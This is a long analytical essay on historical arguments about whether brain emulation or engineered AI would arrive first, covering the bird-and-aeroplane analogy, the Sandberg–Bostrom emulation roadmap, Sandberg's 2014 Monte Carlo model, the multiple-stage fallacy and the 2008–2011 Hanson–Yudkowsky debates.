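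The writer Tim Tyler made the broadest version of the claim in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*. Tyler wrote that water filters are not scanned kidneys, the Hoover Dam is not a scan of a beaver's dam, and people do not tunnel much like moles. He argued that nature proves something is possible and perhaps provides some inspiration, but engineers work out the details themselves. He accepted looking to the brain for clues, but rejected the idea that a complete scan of one person would run on a computer before other kinds of machine intelligence worked. In online discussions he added that people do scan things when they want a copy, as with photographs and sound recordings, which somewhat weakens Hanson's examples.

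Tyler thought this let him predict the order without estimating how long either approach would take. A critic replied that a thing can be easy to build and still come late if nobody knows what to build. He said that an abacus is easier to make than Stonehenge, but that doesn't mean it came first. The critic seems right, because the time it takes to make a machine includes the time it takes to discover a workable design, and we can infer little about that time from the simplicity of the finished aeroplane. Tyler's longer list of cases shows that people usually discover a workable design eventually, but not that they do so before somebody could have made a copy, because in most of his cases nobody was trying to make one.

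Hanson said much the same to Yudkowsky in August 2008, in the comments below one of Yudkowsky's blog posts. Yudkowsky had written there that emulation might be physically possible, but that he wouldn't advise anyone to put venture capital into building a flying machine by emulating a bird. He had also insisted, in capital letters, that AI is extremely hard. Hanson replied that if designing an aeroplane had been hard enough, people might well have flown first by emulating birds. He thought emulation should be doable within about half a century, so another approach would arrive first only if it wasn't extremely hard.

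This was Hanson's best reply, because it shows that the order of arrival depends on both how hard it is to engineer an effect and how hard it is to copy the natural system that produces it. The aeroplane example establishes only the first. Aerodynamics turned out to be manageable with the tools of 1903, while nobody could then have built a bird out of artificial muscle and feather. For AI and emulation, both difficulties were unknown. The historical pattern is still some evidence, since it suggests that people tend to overestimate how long it will take to engineer a natural effect, but a strong enough estimate of either difficulty could outweigh it.

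### What the Wright brothers had from birds, and what they had from engines

*Brains Planes Blimps and Algorithms*, an essay in favour of likening AI to brains, points out that the Wrights spent a lot of time studying birds, though the slogan can give the impression that the aeroplane's inventors ignored them. The Wrights then worked with simple models of lift, tested wings in a wind tunnel and built gliders from what they had learned.

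In a 1900 letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to recover their balance in a gust by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers gave their gliders wings that the pilot could twist with wires to keep the machine level. Orville later said he could think of nothing they had first learned from birds. He compared watching birds to watching a magician, whose trick is easy to spot only when you already know it. The brothers took at most a principle from birds, and other builders soon got the same effect with ailerons, which are hinged flaps that no bird has.

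For AI, the aeroplane is a precedent for engineers borrowing an idea from the brain and building it in their own way. It doesn't support the view that they will manage without neuroscience or the view that they need to copy the brain.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the history of flight to argue about dates, which Yudkowsky had declined to do. Kokotajlo suspected that insight had mattered less than engines. A research assistant collected figures on the power-to-weight ratios of early engines, and the graph showed that people first flew around the time engines caught up with bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade. If he is right, someone in 1880 could have made a fair guess at the date after all by following the trend in engines.

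The assistant could not find figures for many of the engines, and most of the data points for steam engines use the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo had formed his hunch before seeing the data, but he already knew when the Wrights flew. Still, a rival machine from the same month fits his account quite well. Samuel Langley's aircraft had an engine about four times as powerful as the Wrights' and not much heavier, but the aircraft fell into the Potomac River nine days before they succeeded. Better engines had brought several people close to flying, and the Wrights succeeded first because of their understanding of control.

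Kokotajlo defended the idea that transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive soon after computers could train a neural network as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime. Critics had objected that brains have many important properties that nobody can reproduce. He replied that this would be true even if AI were easy to build. Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth difficult, and a long childhood is dangerous, so evolution favours small brains and inborn instincts. It therefore produces intricate, efficient designs where a bigger and cruder one might have worked. Before 1903 nobody understood how buzzards soared without flapping, but engineers could build aeroplanes without understanding it.

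On this view, a critic has to show that AI needs the missing property and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo thought the human ability to learn from little data might meet that standard, though he wasn't convinced. He called flight only weak evidence and wanted someone to study more attempts to design something with an obvious biological counterpart, to see whether flight was typical.

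His argument affects the two routes differently, although he was not writing about emulation. If much of the brain's intricacy is there because evolution had to economise, an engineer can leave it out. Someone copying a brain has to reproduce it unless they first learn which parts of it the brain's behaviour depends on.

Kokotajlo wrote that with engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, people could fly in very crude machines, because extra power makes it easier to find a design that works. In 1994, Hanson had pictured computers becoming as powerful as brains before anyone found a use for the power. Kokotajlo's argument implies that the power itself shortens the search for engineered AI. Faster computers also help emulation, since they can run more detailed models, but they can't make up for synapse strengths that no scanner has measured.

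## 2008 to 2014: whether scanning, cell models and computing must all be ready together

Brain emulation needs several hard technologies at once, including scanning, cell models and computing, so it has to wait for the slowest of them. A project with superb computers would have nothing to run if it couldn't measure synapses, and perfect scans would only give it images unless it also had cell models. This is a reason to expect emulation late that doesn't depend on the analogy with birds.

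The length of the wait depends on what each technology has to achieve. Sandberg and Bostrom tried to estimate this in their 2008 roadmap, and their answers varied enormously with the amount of detail in the model.

### What each level of detail demands

For most of their eleven levels of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power a human emulation would need to run as fast as a living brain. They multiplied the number of things the model tracks by the operations each one needs per time step and by the number of time steps per second. At level 5, for example, the model follows voltages and currents along the branches of every neuron. They divided the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments and allowed about a thousand operations per compartment per step, at 10,000 steps per second, which comes to 10^22 FLOP/s.

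Then they asked when a million dollars would buy that much computing. The computing power that a dollar bought was growing tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Single neurons that fire spikes, and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
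| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes are | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

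The figure for level 4 seems to be a mistake, because the factors listed beside it multiply to 10^19. If computers keep improving at these rates, a tenfold increase in the computing required delays emulation by only four to six years. A project with a billion dollars to spend on computers could start 11 to 19 years before the dates in the table. Memory looked easier to obtain than processing power. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy enough memory for level 4 or 5 by 2019.

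The choice of level matters much more. Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, and the computing power required rises ten-million-fold across that range. This moves the date from 2019 to 2044 on the supercomputer trend, and from 2042 to 2087 on the trend for ordinary computers. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough, but that follows only from the supercomputer trend.

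The level also determines what kind of scanner the project needs. For levels 4 and 5, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that electron microscopes already had sufficient resolution and that the remaining difficulty was the size of a brain. At the speeds of 2008, imaging ten cubic millimetres of tissue at full resolution would have taken 200 to 2,000 years, depending on the machine. In the faster approach they sketched, a thousand slicing machines, each ten times as fast as the existing prototype, could cut up a whole human brain in three and a half years. A thousand microscopes with a thousand electron beams each could then image it in under four years, if only a tenth of the tissue needed the finest resolution.

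From level 6 on, the scanner has to record which molecules are present and how much there is of each, and sharper pictures don't help much with that. Sandberg and Bostrom called recording this information "a major research challenge". So a suitable microscope existed for all but one of the levels in the range the experts favoured.

Turning the scan into a model was a further problem. At the time, people traced cell membranes by hand at a rate of one to two hours per cubic micrometre, so a cubic millimetre would have taken one person more than 100,000 years of continuous work. Software can take over the tracing, but it can't recover information that the image doesn't contain. For instance, "silent" synapses lack the receptors they need to respond, but they look the same as working ones under an electron microscope.

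### If the model has to follow molecules

Jones objects that neurons compute with molecules. He wrote on Soft Machines that a complete description of a brain's state would have to include the location, number and state of the relevant molecules. In The Conversation's *Could we upload a brain to a computer*, he added that nobody knows how many molecules a brain contains, let alone how many are vital to its function.

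If he means that the model must follow each molecule separately, it has to run at level 10, which takes 10^43 FLOP/s, 10^21 times as much as level 5. The extra computing would delay the date by 78 years on one trend and 133 on the other, and both trends would have to continue for a century or more.

But his description also fits levels 7 to 9, which include the numbers, states and locations of proteins but not the movement of each one. These levels require 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP/s. On the supercomputer trend, that much computing power would arrive 15 to 30 years later than the amount needed for level 5, a serious but not prohibitive delay. Two of the workshop experts thought that early emulations might need elements from level 8 or 9 until researchers learned what they could leave out.

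Jones's claim is a bigger problem for forecasts of scanning than for forecasts of computing. Forecasters could at least extrapolate a trend for computers, but they had none for a machine that records the state of the proteins throughout a human brain. Jones also pointed out that a dead brain has lost its electrical state. Sandberg and Bostrom had considered this and were less worried. People have recovered from nearly drowning in cold water after their brain activity had stopped for a time, so a copy that started without the electrical state would probably lose only its most recent memories.

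### The latest of three dates

The conjunctive argument says that emulation can't arrive before the last of its components. If T stands for the year in which something is good enough, then:

T(emulation) = max[T(scanning), T(cell models), T(computing)]

Emulation needs scanning, cell models and computing, so the chance that it arrives by a given year is the chance that all three are ready by then. Suppose the chances are 0.5 for scanning, 0.4 for cell models and 0.8 for computing. If the three are independent, the joint chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. Even if they aren't independent, the joint chance can't exceed 0.4, the chance of the least likely component. It reaches 0.4 if scanning and computing are always ready when the cell models are.

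If emulation needs scanning, cell models and computing, it arrives when the last of the three is ready. Engineered AI arrives at the earlier of two dates if either of two approaches would work. Suppose the dates are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2030 and 2090. A single date then averages 2060. The latest of three averages 2075, because the average maximum of n such dates lies n/(n + 1) of the way through the period. The earlier of two averages 2050, a third of the way through.

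In this example no technology is harder than any other, yet emulation comes 25 years after engineered AI on average. Emulation comes first only if all three of its dates are earlier than both of the AI dates, which happens one time in ten. Much of this result comes from assuming that each approach to AI depends on a single date while emulation depends on three.

### Sandberg's simulation of 2014

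Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, applied the same formula with his own estimates of each component. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this many times. In each of Sandberg's 100,000 simulated histories, emulation arrived once somebody could afford enough computing power, could scan a human brain, and knew enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

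He chose the inputs like this:

- **Level of detail:** a random level centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level. This sets the computing power required.
- **Budget for computers:** between a million and a billion dollars, with each tenfold step equally likely.
- **Computing power per dollar:** curves fitted to past data that rise steeply and eventually level off, because physics limits what a computer can do.
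- **Start of research on the scale of whole brains:** some time in the following 30 years.
- **Scanning:** about ten years after that start, with a standard deviation of ten years.
- **Neuroscience:** counted from the same start, but with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Sandberg treated scanning as an engineering project that might take about as long as sequencing the human genome did. He found neuroscience the hardest to estimate. Past projects offer little guidance there, because researchers must learn much more about the problem before they can tell which ones it resembles.

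Of the histories in which emulation arrived, 2.4% had it before 2040, a quarter by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. In 20% of all the histories, emulation never arrived because computers levelled off before they were powerful enough. Including those histories lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%. Sandberg also assumed that the neuroscience problem has a solution, and did not try to estimate the chance that it has none. The year 2064 is therefore his median date if emulation is feasible, not a forecast that it will probably exist by then. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, suggested that the three technologies could be ready very roughly by mid-century, according to the summary by KatjaGrace.

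Computing was the last component to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. This seems odd when so many of the objections to emulation concern the cell models, but the result depends heavily on the data. Sandberg also tried an older set of computer performance figures compiled by the economist William Nordhaus. The median hardly changed, moving to 2059, but neuroscience came last in 51% of cases, computing in 32% and scanning in 17%. More than half of the histories never reached emulation. When he instead fitted a plain exponential curve, which never levels off, the median moved to 2115 and computing was generally last. The exponential was slower because it followed the long-run trend and missed the faster growth since 2000.

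So the simulation gives little reason to name any one component as the bottleneck. Sandberg wrote that in many ways it only combined his own guesses. It also left out the cost of scanning and electricity. He estimated separately that most of the emulations would use far more energy than a biological brain, and some would need more than the world's electricity production. But he also required every emulation to run at full speed, so builders who accepted a slower one could have it sooner.

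The simulation does support Jones on one point, that following every molecule would put emulation out of reach. Sandberg found that emulation was unlikely to be feasible if it needed more than about 10^27 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he put at roughly the level of proteins. The units look wrong, since 10^27 MIPS is 10^33 instructions per second and the 2008 table gives 10^26 FLOP/s for level 7. But level 10 needs far more than either figure. He also cited a calculation that a computer using single atoms as bits could manage at most 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. By that measure, such a computer would have to weigh at least a tonne to run level 10.

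Which component is ready last also affects how soon emulations become cheap, and Hanson cared most about whether emulation or engineered AI would be cheap first. If computing is last, the first emulation is built as soon as someone can afford the hardware, which in Sandberg's model may cost up to a billion dollars. He thought an emulation would begin to compete with human workers at about a million. At the rates in the roadmap, a thousandfold fall in price takes 11 to 19 years, and somebody might finish an engineered AI in that time. If neuroscience is last, computers will have become cheaper during the wait, so a million dollars might run a great many emulations from the start.

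### Engineered AI has requirements of its own

Comparing three dates for emulation with one for engineered AI is unfair if AI also needs several things. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence*, one participant argued that AI needs only a theoretical breakthrough, while emulation needs new machines and perhaps whole new industries to build them. A theorist with a brilliant idea can start writing the paper tomorrow, but an experimentalist must first apply for a grant to buy equipment. Somebody else asked why AI should take only one clever insight, and not a series of insights comparable to a long engineering project. A defender of the claim then conceded that AI might take a large series of insights.

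If AI requires a series of insights, it too must wait for all of them. In the example with dates between 2030 and 2090, suppose that each of the two approaches to AI needs two separate things. AI then arrives in 2062 on average, instead of 2050. If each approach needs three things, as emulation does, the average is about 2069, only six years before emulation, and AI keeps that lead only because it has two ways to succeed.

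There may also be more than one way to achieve emulation. A scan might come from an electron microscope alone, or from array tomography, in which technicians repeatedly stain the same slices to show different molecules. Builders might use ordinary processors or design special chips. If each of the three components could be achieved in either of two independent ways, the average arrival date for emulation in the example would be about 2063 instead of 2075.

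The levels of detail are also partly alternatives, since extra computing power can make up for some gaps in understanding. The formula should therefore apply to each adequate level separately, with emulation arriving once all the components for any one level are ready. Having alternatives helps less with scanning, since a more detailed model usually needs a more detailed scan.

Adding up alternatives can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how someone can make an outcome look too likely by listing many ways it could happen. Suppose a forecaster lists five approaches to AI and gives each a 20% chance of success by some year. If the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. But if all five depend on the same undiscovered learning method, that chance may be little more than 20%.

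### Components that share causes

The figure of 0.16 depended on the assumption that the three components of emulation are independent, which is hard to defend. The difficulty of all three depends on how much detail is needed to copy what a brain cell does. If little detail is needed, scanning, cell modelling and computing would all be easier.

Suppose cells are equally likely to be simple or complicated in this sense. If they are simple, the chances that scanning, cell models and computing are ready by the given year are 0.8, 0.7 and 1.0. If they are complicated, the chances are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. These average to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, as before. But the chance that all three are ready is 0.56 in the simple case and 0.012 in the complicated one, which averages to about 0.29. That is nearly twice the 0.16 we get by assuming independence, and almost all of it comes from the simple case.

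Sandberg and Bostrom also expected the technologies to develop in clusters. Better microscopes make image-processing software more useful, for example, and better models of neurons create demand for faster computers. They saw few cases in which work on one capability couldn't begin until another was complete. But because the technologies are linked, slow progress in one area reduces demand and funding for the rest. More money would also speed up some components more than others, since it can pay for a warehouse of microscopes but does less to improve understanding of how neurons work.

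### The multiple-stage fallacy

A list of stages can also mislead because whoever writes it chooses how many stages to include. Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would need to survive and given him about an even chance at each. Trump won the nomination the following year.

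Arguments that multiply the probabilities of several stages can go wrong in three ways. People forget that success at the early stages suggests the project is more feasible than it first seemed, which should raise the probability of success at the later ones. They include stages that could be bypassed. They also hesitate to give any stage a probability near one, so a longer list produces a smaller answer whatever the subject. *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that motivated sceptics will be tempted to list more stages to get a smaller answer.

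A sceptic could misuse the 2008 roadmap by multiplying the chances of its parts. Sandberg and Bostrom divided the three main capabilities needed for emulation into 20 smaller ones, from removing noise in images to simulating a body. If each had a seemingly generous 90% chance of being ready by some year, multiplying the 20 chances would give emulation a chance of only 12%. Yet image processing was already a mature field in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom didn't expect body simulation to be a major bottleneck. Dividing engineered AI into 20 capabilities and giving each a 90% chance would also produce 12%.

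Yudkowsky's worst example was a page by Jeff Kaufman that broke down the chances of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method but defended careful breakdowns. He has the mathematics on his side, because this equation is true of any three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

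The solution is to estimate each later probability assuming that the earlier stages have succeeded. If scanners can record a whole human brain and good cell models exist in a given year, the field probably also has large budgets and a great deal of commercial interest. The chance that computers are ready too should then be higher than the 0.8 that seemed right when computing was considered alone.

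### How large the handicap is

The conjunctive argument about emulation avoids the worst of these mistakes when it has only three stages. All three are necessary, since copying a particular brain requires scanning it, modelling its cells and running the model on a computer. The formula holds, but it can't be used by itself to work out how much later than AI the last component will arrive.

A fairer comparison leaves out computing, which both emulation and engineered AI need. A slowdown in computing would delay both, though perhaps not equally. Emulation also needs scanning and cell models, and engineered AI also needs AI research. Suppose that computing isn't the last to arrive, and that the dates for the other three are independent and equally likely to be the latest. Then emulation comes first only if AI research finishes last, and the chance of that is one in three. If scanning and cell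 models always arrive together, they count as one, and the chance is one in two.

For someone who has no other reason to think any of the dates earlier or later, needing both scanning and cell models therefore changes the odds from even to at worst two to one against emulation. This is a much smaller handicap than the one in ten of the earlier example, and a good estimate of how hard AI research is could easily outweigh it. Hanson had such an estimate in 1994: designing a mind was one of the hardest tasks people would ever attempt. If that was right, emulation could still come first even if it were delayed until its slowest component was ready.

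## 2008 to 2011: the order of arrival in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. The posts are reprinted with some of the comments in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they were mainly arguing about "foom", the idea that an AI might improve itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. But it was hard to discuss this without saying what sort of machine they had in mind, so they also argued about whether engineered AI or brain emulation would come first.

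On 18 November, Hanson summarised his and Yudkowsky's positions in *Setting the Stage*. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century and that emulation and "direct hand-coding" were both feasible. Hanson expected emulation to succeed first, while Yudkowsky expected hand-coding to win, a disagreement Hanson called modest. They disagreed much more about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

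Hanson's case that emulation would arrive first rested on two estimates. For AI, he took the field's slow progress at face value, along with the opinion of most older AI researchers that success was many decades away. For emulation, he relied on technology trends, which suggested two to six decades, or some time between 2028 and 2068. The two estimates overlap a good deal, so they only slightly favor emulation.

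Yudkowsky gave no dates of his own. He wrote that he used to calculate when computers would match the brain, but stopped when he realised that the figure applied only to someone who reproduced the brain's algorithms. For a program designed differently, the hardware needed would depend on how clever the designers were.

### A world with emulations and no other AI

On 22 November Hanson posted *Emulations Go Foom*, a long description of how emulations might arrive and spread. In the comments he said that the scenario assumed emulation "without other forms of machine intelligence" and that discussing the chances of this would take other posts. The post therefore describes what would happen if emulation came first, and gives no evidence that it will.

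In the story, dozens of groups try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. They make their models as faithful as they can afford. Most run out of money within a decade, but eventually one produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative.

The first emulation may cost far more to run than a person earns. The economist James Miller, in a guest post, expected it to be wildly expensive. Its makers would therefore try many ways to cut corners, checking after each one that the emulation was still sane. Hanson expected them to reduce the cost by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, after which further savings would be hard to find. They would start selling emulations when the cost fell well below the wages of some profession.

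### Copying a bird and making the copy cheaper

Yudkowsky objected that it was one thing to suggest emulating a whole bird, but a "much, much stronger claim" that people could make the emulation several orders of magnitude more efficient without understanding how it works.

This is a serious problem for Hanson, who cared mostly about which route would first produce *cheap* workers. Suppose an emulated accountant costs a thousand times a human accountant's wage. If the builders can lower that cost only by learning how the accountant's brain does accounts, they will learn what the designers of an engineered AI need to know. They could then write an accounting program without emulating the rest of the brain. Yudkowsky added that anyone who could find a thousandfold saving without driving the emulations mad could also upgrade their minds.

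Hanson replied that he was measuring the savings against a first emulation that would probably be much too detailed. Its builders wouldn't know which details mattered, so they would include as much as they could. Once it worked, they could remove details. For instance, they might hold the concentration of some chemical at its average level and talk to the emulation for a while. If it still made sense, they would know that the model didn't need to track changes in that chemical, even if they had no idea what the chemical did.

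By the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, a team that started with a model of the small molecules inside each cell would cut the computing power it needed by a factor of a thousand if it found that modeling voltages and currents was enough. If simple spiking neurons were enough, it would cut that by at least another factor of a thousand.

This partly answers Yudkowsky. Trial and error can remove parts the model never needed, but it can't reduce the computation that the necessary parts require. Someone has to know what the emulation's visual system does before they can replace it with a shorter program that does the same job. Hanson expected that ways to save computation would soon become hard to find, which fits this limit quite well.

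The amount of unnecessary detail in the first emulation also depends on which component arrives last. If it is computing power, builders will have barely enough to run a working model and might find little to remove. If cell models arrive last, builders will have computing power to spare, so they can include a lot of unnecessary detail and remove it later. Hanson's savings are therefore likely to be largest when computing power is already plentiful and they are least needed.

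The trials also raise an ethical problem, since a failed trial might leave an emulated person insane. Yudkowsky thought the process was completely unethical and said it involved torture and murder. Hanson saw nothing obviously wrong with experimenting on oneself or on an emulation that had volunteered. Builders who had to find volunteers for every risky change would presumably make slower progress than those in his story.

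### How long emulation would stay ahead

Carl Shulman, who also wrote guest posts for the debate, accepted Hanson's emulation scenario and asked when hand-coded AI would appear in it. He told Hanson to imagine studying the relevant research for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that each ran a thousand times faster than a person. He asked whether the copies would really be unable to build a superhuman AI within a month. Each copy would have about 80 years to work in that month, or 80 million years of research in total. The copies could also experiment on working emulations to learn how human minds work.

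Hanson had written in the post that, judging by his time in AI research, the harder problems of redesigning minds would be very hard, though a society made so rich by emulations might well solve them. He was more explicit about the order in December, in *Two Visions of Heritage*, where he said that people might become ems within the next century and that "later" someone could make AIs by moving the content of minds into new architectures. He expected AI of a new design to arrive eventually, but thought it would inherit what emulations already knew.

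Shulman therefore suggests that emulation's lead might be short, at least by the calendar, without objecting to the idea that emulation would come first. But an emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a person would experience a two-year lead as two thousand years.

Shulman also offered a small mathematical model in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. Let s be the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation, h the amount of computer hardware the project has, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. As the researchers learn more, e rises, so it is a function of s. Knowledge then grows at the rate

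ds/dt = h · e(s)

If e is proportional to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes the intervals a tenth as long. If e rises faster than s, growth speeds up, and if e rises more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last. Shulman thought a project using a large share of a country's computers could achieve explosive improvement.

In these terms, Yudkowsky's bird objection is a claim about how e changes over time. If researchers can only strip out needless detail, e rises for a while and then levels off. After that, knowledge grows by the same amount every year, and emulations get cheaper only if hardware does. To raise e further, researchers have to understand how the mind works, and those who manage that are well on the way to engineered AI.

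### Whether intelligence is mostly insight or mostly content

By December both men had traced their disagreement to the same question. Hanson, in *Wrapping Up*, distinguished a system's "architecture", meaning its most important and least modular features, from its "content", the many small parts that people can add one at a time. He suspected that the dispute depended entirely on how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people could find insights about it. A day later, in *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky described asking himself how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail.

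Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He illustrated the alternative with imaginary creatures that evolve arithmetic piecemeal. They first become able to add five to things, and later to add six to odd numbers. Eventually they have so many special cases that general addition would bring them no further advantage. A person who understands addition can replace all of these special cases with one short rule.

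If intelligence is like addition, engineers can look for the rule instead of copying a brain's enormous collection of parts. Slow progress in the past is then weak evidence about when AI will arrive, since one discovery might make the remaining work much easier. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorised long lists of things to do with acid and complained about how hard it was to make the Philosopher's Stone. Once scientists understood chemistry, they got further with less trouble and had a better idea of what was impossible.

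The same post contains his most direct statement about emulation. He listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence, including duplicating a brain from precise scans and evolving a mind inside a computer. He granted that these two would eventually work, given enough time and resources, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. He did not say the same of another approach on the list, buying a computer as powerful as a brain and running the best available neural networks on it, which is fairly close to how companies later built large language models.

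Hanson thought some systems are just a mass of details, and that people can master them only by mastering the details. His example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw what computers could do for their users long before most people, and he wanted his team to use its tools to make better tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

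Hanson returned to the theme in February 2010 with *Is the City-ularity Near?*, which compares minds to cities. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because of how people had organised what stood on it. Nobody understands at a deep level why the city works so well. Hanson didn't expect a genius to discover a theory of cities and build a vastly better one, because a city works by getting a great many details right. For the same reason, he doubted that anyone would design a far better mind from scratch.

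Hanson didn't mention emulation in that post, but the comparison fits his case for it, because someone who could copy New York in every detail, including its residents, wouldn't need a theory of cities.

### The argument over Cyc

The two men also disagreed about Cyc, a project the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts and rules in a logical language. Lenat believed that content was the bottleneck in AI and that researchers spent too much effort on architecture. In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson praised Cyc's size and scope, but thought it contained only a small fraction of what people know and so gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. He was forecasting from the content view, measuring AI's progress by how much knowledge its builders had collected.

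Yudkowsky thought that Cyc had hardly any knowledge. He suggested testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a random string of characters and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. He said Cyc might be able to count and check some simple logic, but its statements about the world would be empty, because the meaning had been in the minds of the people who read them.

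Hanson replied that a person would fail the test too. If someone replaced every word you heard or spoke with a random one, you couldn't hold a conversation. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of conversation, but it doesn't vindicate Cyc. A person in that position could still find the kitchen and make lunch, while Cyc had only words to work with. On either reading of the project, human-level AI looked distant if people kept building it Lenat's way. The disagreement was over whether there was a much shorter way.

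Yudkowsky's best evidence for a shorter route to AI came from chimpanzees. Their brains are about a quarter the size of ours and have a similar layout, and he put the DNA we share with them at 95%, but four chimpanzees together can't do what one person can. A fairly small change in design therefore seems to have made an enormous difference in ability. Hanson could answer that the change let people learn from one another, and that the content they accumulated explains the rest of the difference. One listener at the 2011 debate mentioned his view that social skills were what separated humans from chimpanzees.

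The comparison has another weakness as evidence about the order of arrival. It suggests that the step from a chimpanzee's mind to a human's is short, but it doesn't show that a chimpanzee's mind is easy to build. Yudkowsky himself called the human brain a layer of icing on a chimpanzee cake. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the chimpanzee brain, and in 2008 no AI could do everything a chimpanzee does.

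### From the nature of intelligence to the order of arrival

In a comment on Yudkowsky's alchemy post, Hanson argued that emulation might still arrive first even if intelligence does come from a few deep insights. He asked how many insights AI would need and how often they occur, and he thought the record so far was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that people should first ask whether compact insights exist, and only then how soon anyone is likely to find them.

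A rough calculation shows how much the order of arrival depends on Hanson's two numbers. If emulation takes 40 years, the middle of his range, and researchers make one major discovery about intelligence every five years, AI comes first as long as it needs no more than seven discoveries. At one discovery every ten years, that limit falls to three. Yudkowsky could therefore be completely right about what intelligence is and still be wrong about which technology arrives first.

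The content view doesn't settle the matter either. Hanson's forecast assumed that content would accumulate slowly, as it had in Cyc and in ordinary software. If a program could gather its own content by reading, the amount it needed might not delay it much. That leaves four cases:

| What AI mostly needs | How engineers get it | Likely order |
|---|---|---|
| A few deep insights | They find them within a few decades | Engineered AI first |
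| A few deep insights | They find them very slowly | Emulation first, if it is feasible |
| A mass of content | People build it up piece by piece | Emulation first, if it is feasible |
| A mass of content | Programs learn it for themselves | Engineered AI first |

Yudkowsky argued for the first case and Hanson for the third. They said little about the fourth, in which a mind needs a vast amount of content, as Hanson argued, but can acquire it faster than he expected. Yudkowsky would probably have said that a program able to learn so much must already contain the important insight. That is partly a dispute about words, and what we call the learning method doesn't change the forecast.

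In a later research proposal, Hanson separated the possibilities more clearly than he had in 2008. He wrote that the first human-level AI might come from emulations, from a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, or from a dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds. The last two are both engineered AI, so his doubts about a sudden breakthrough count against only one of the two ways engineered AI could arrive first.

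### The debate at Jane Street in 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion, again about takeoff, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against.

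Hanson reported in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and favoured Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He put "won" in quotation marks and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. Yudkowsky lost 13 votes and Hanson lost 7, and one person who had heard the recording said that those 20 voters had become undecided. The audience was not voting on whether emulation or engineered AI would come first.

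In summarizing his position, Hanson returned to the dispute over insight. He thought it quite unlikely that one team would find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. Someone can accept this and still expect engineered AI to come first, through small improvements by many teams over several decades.

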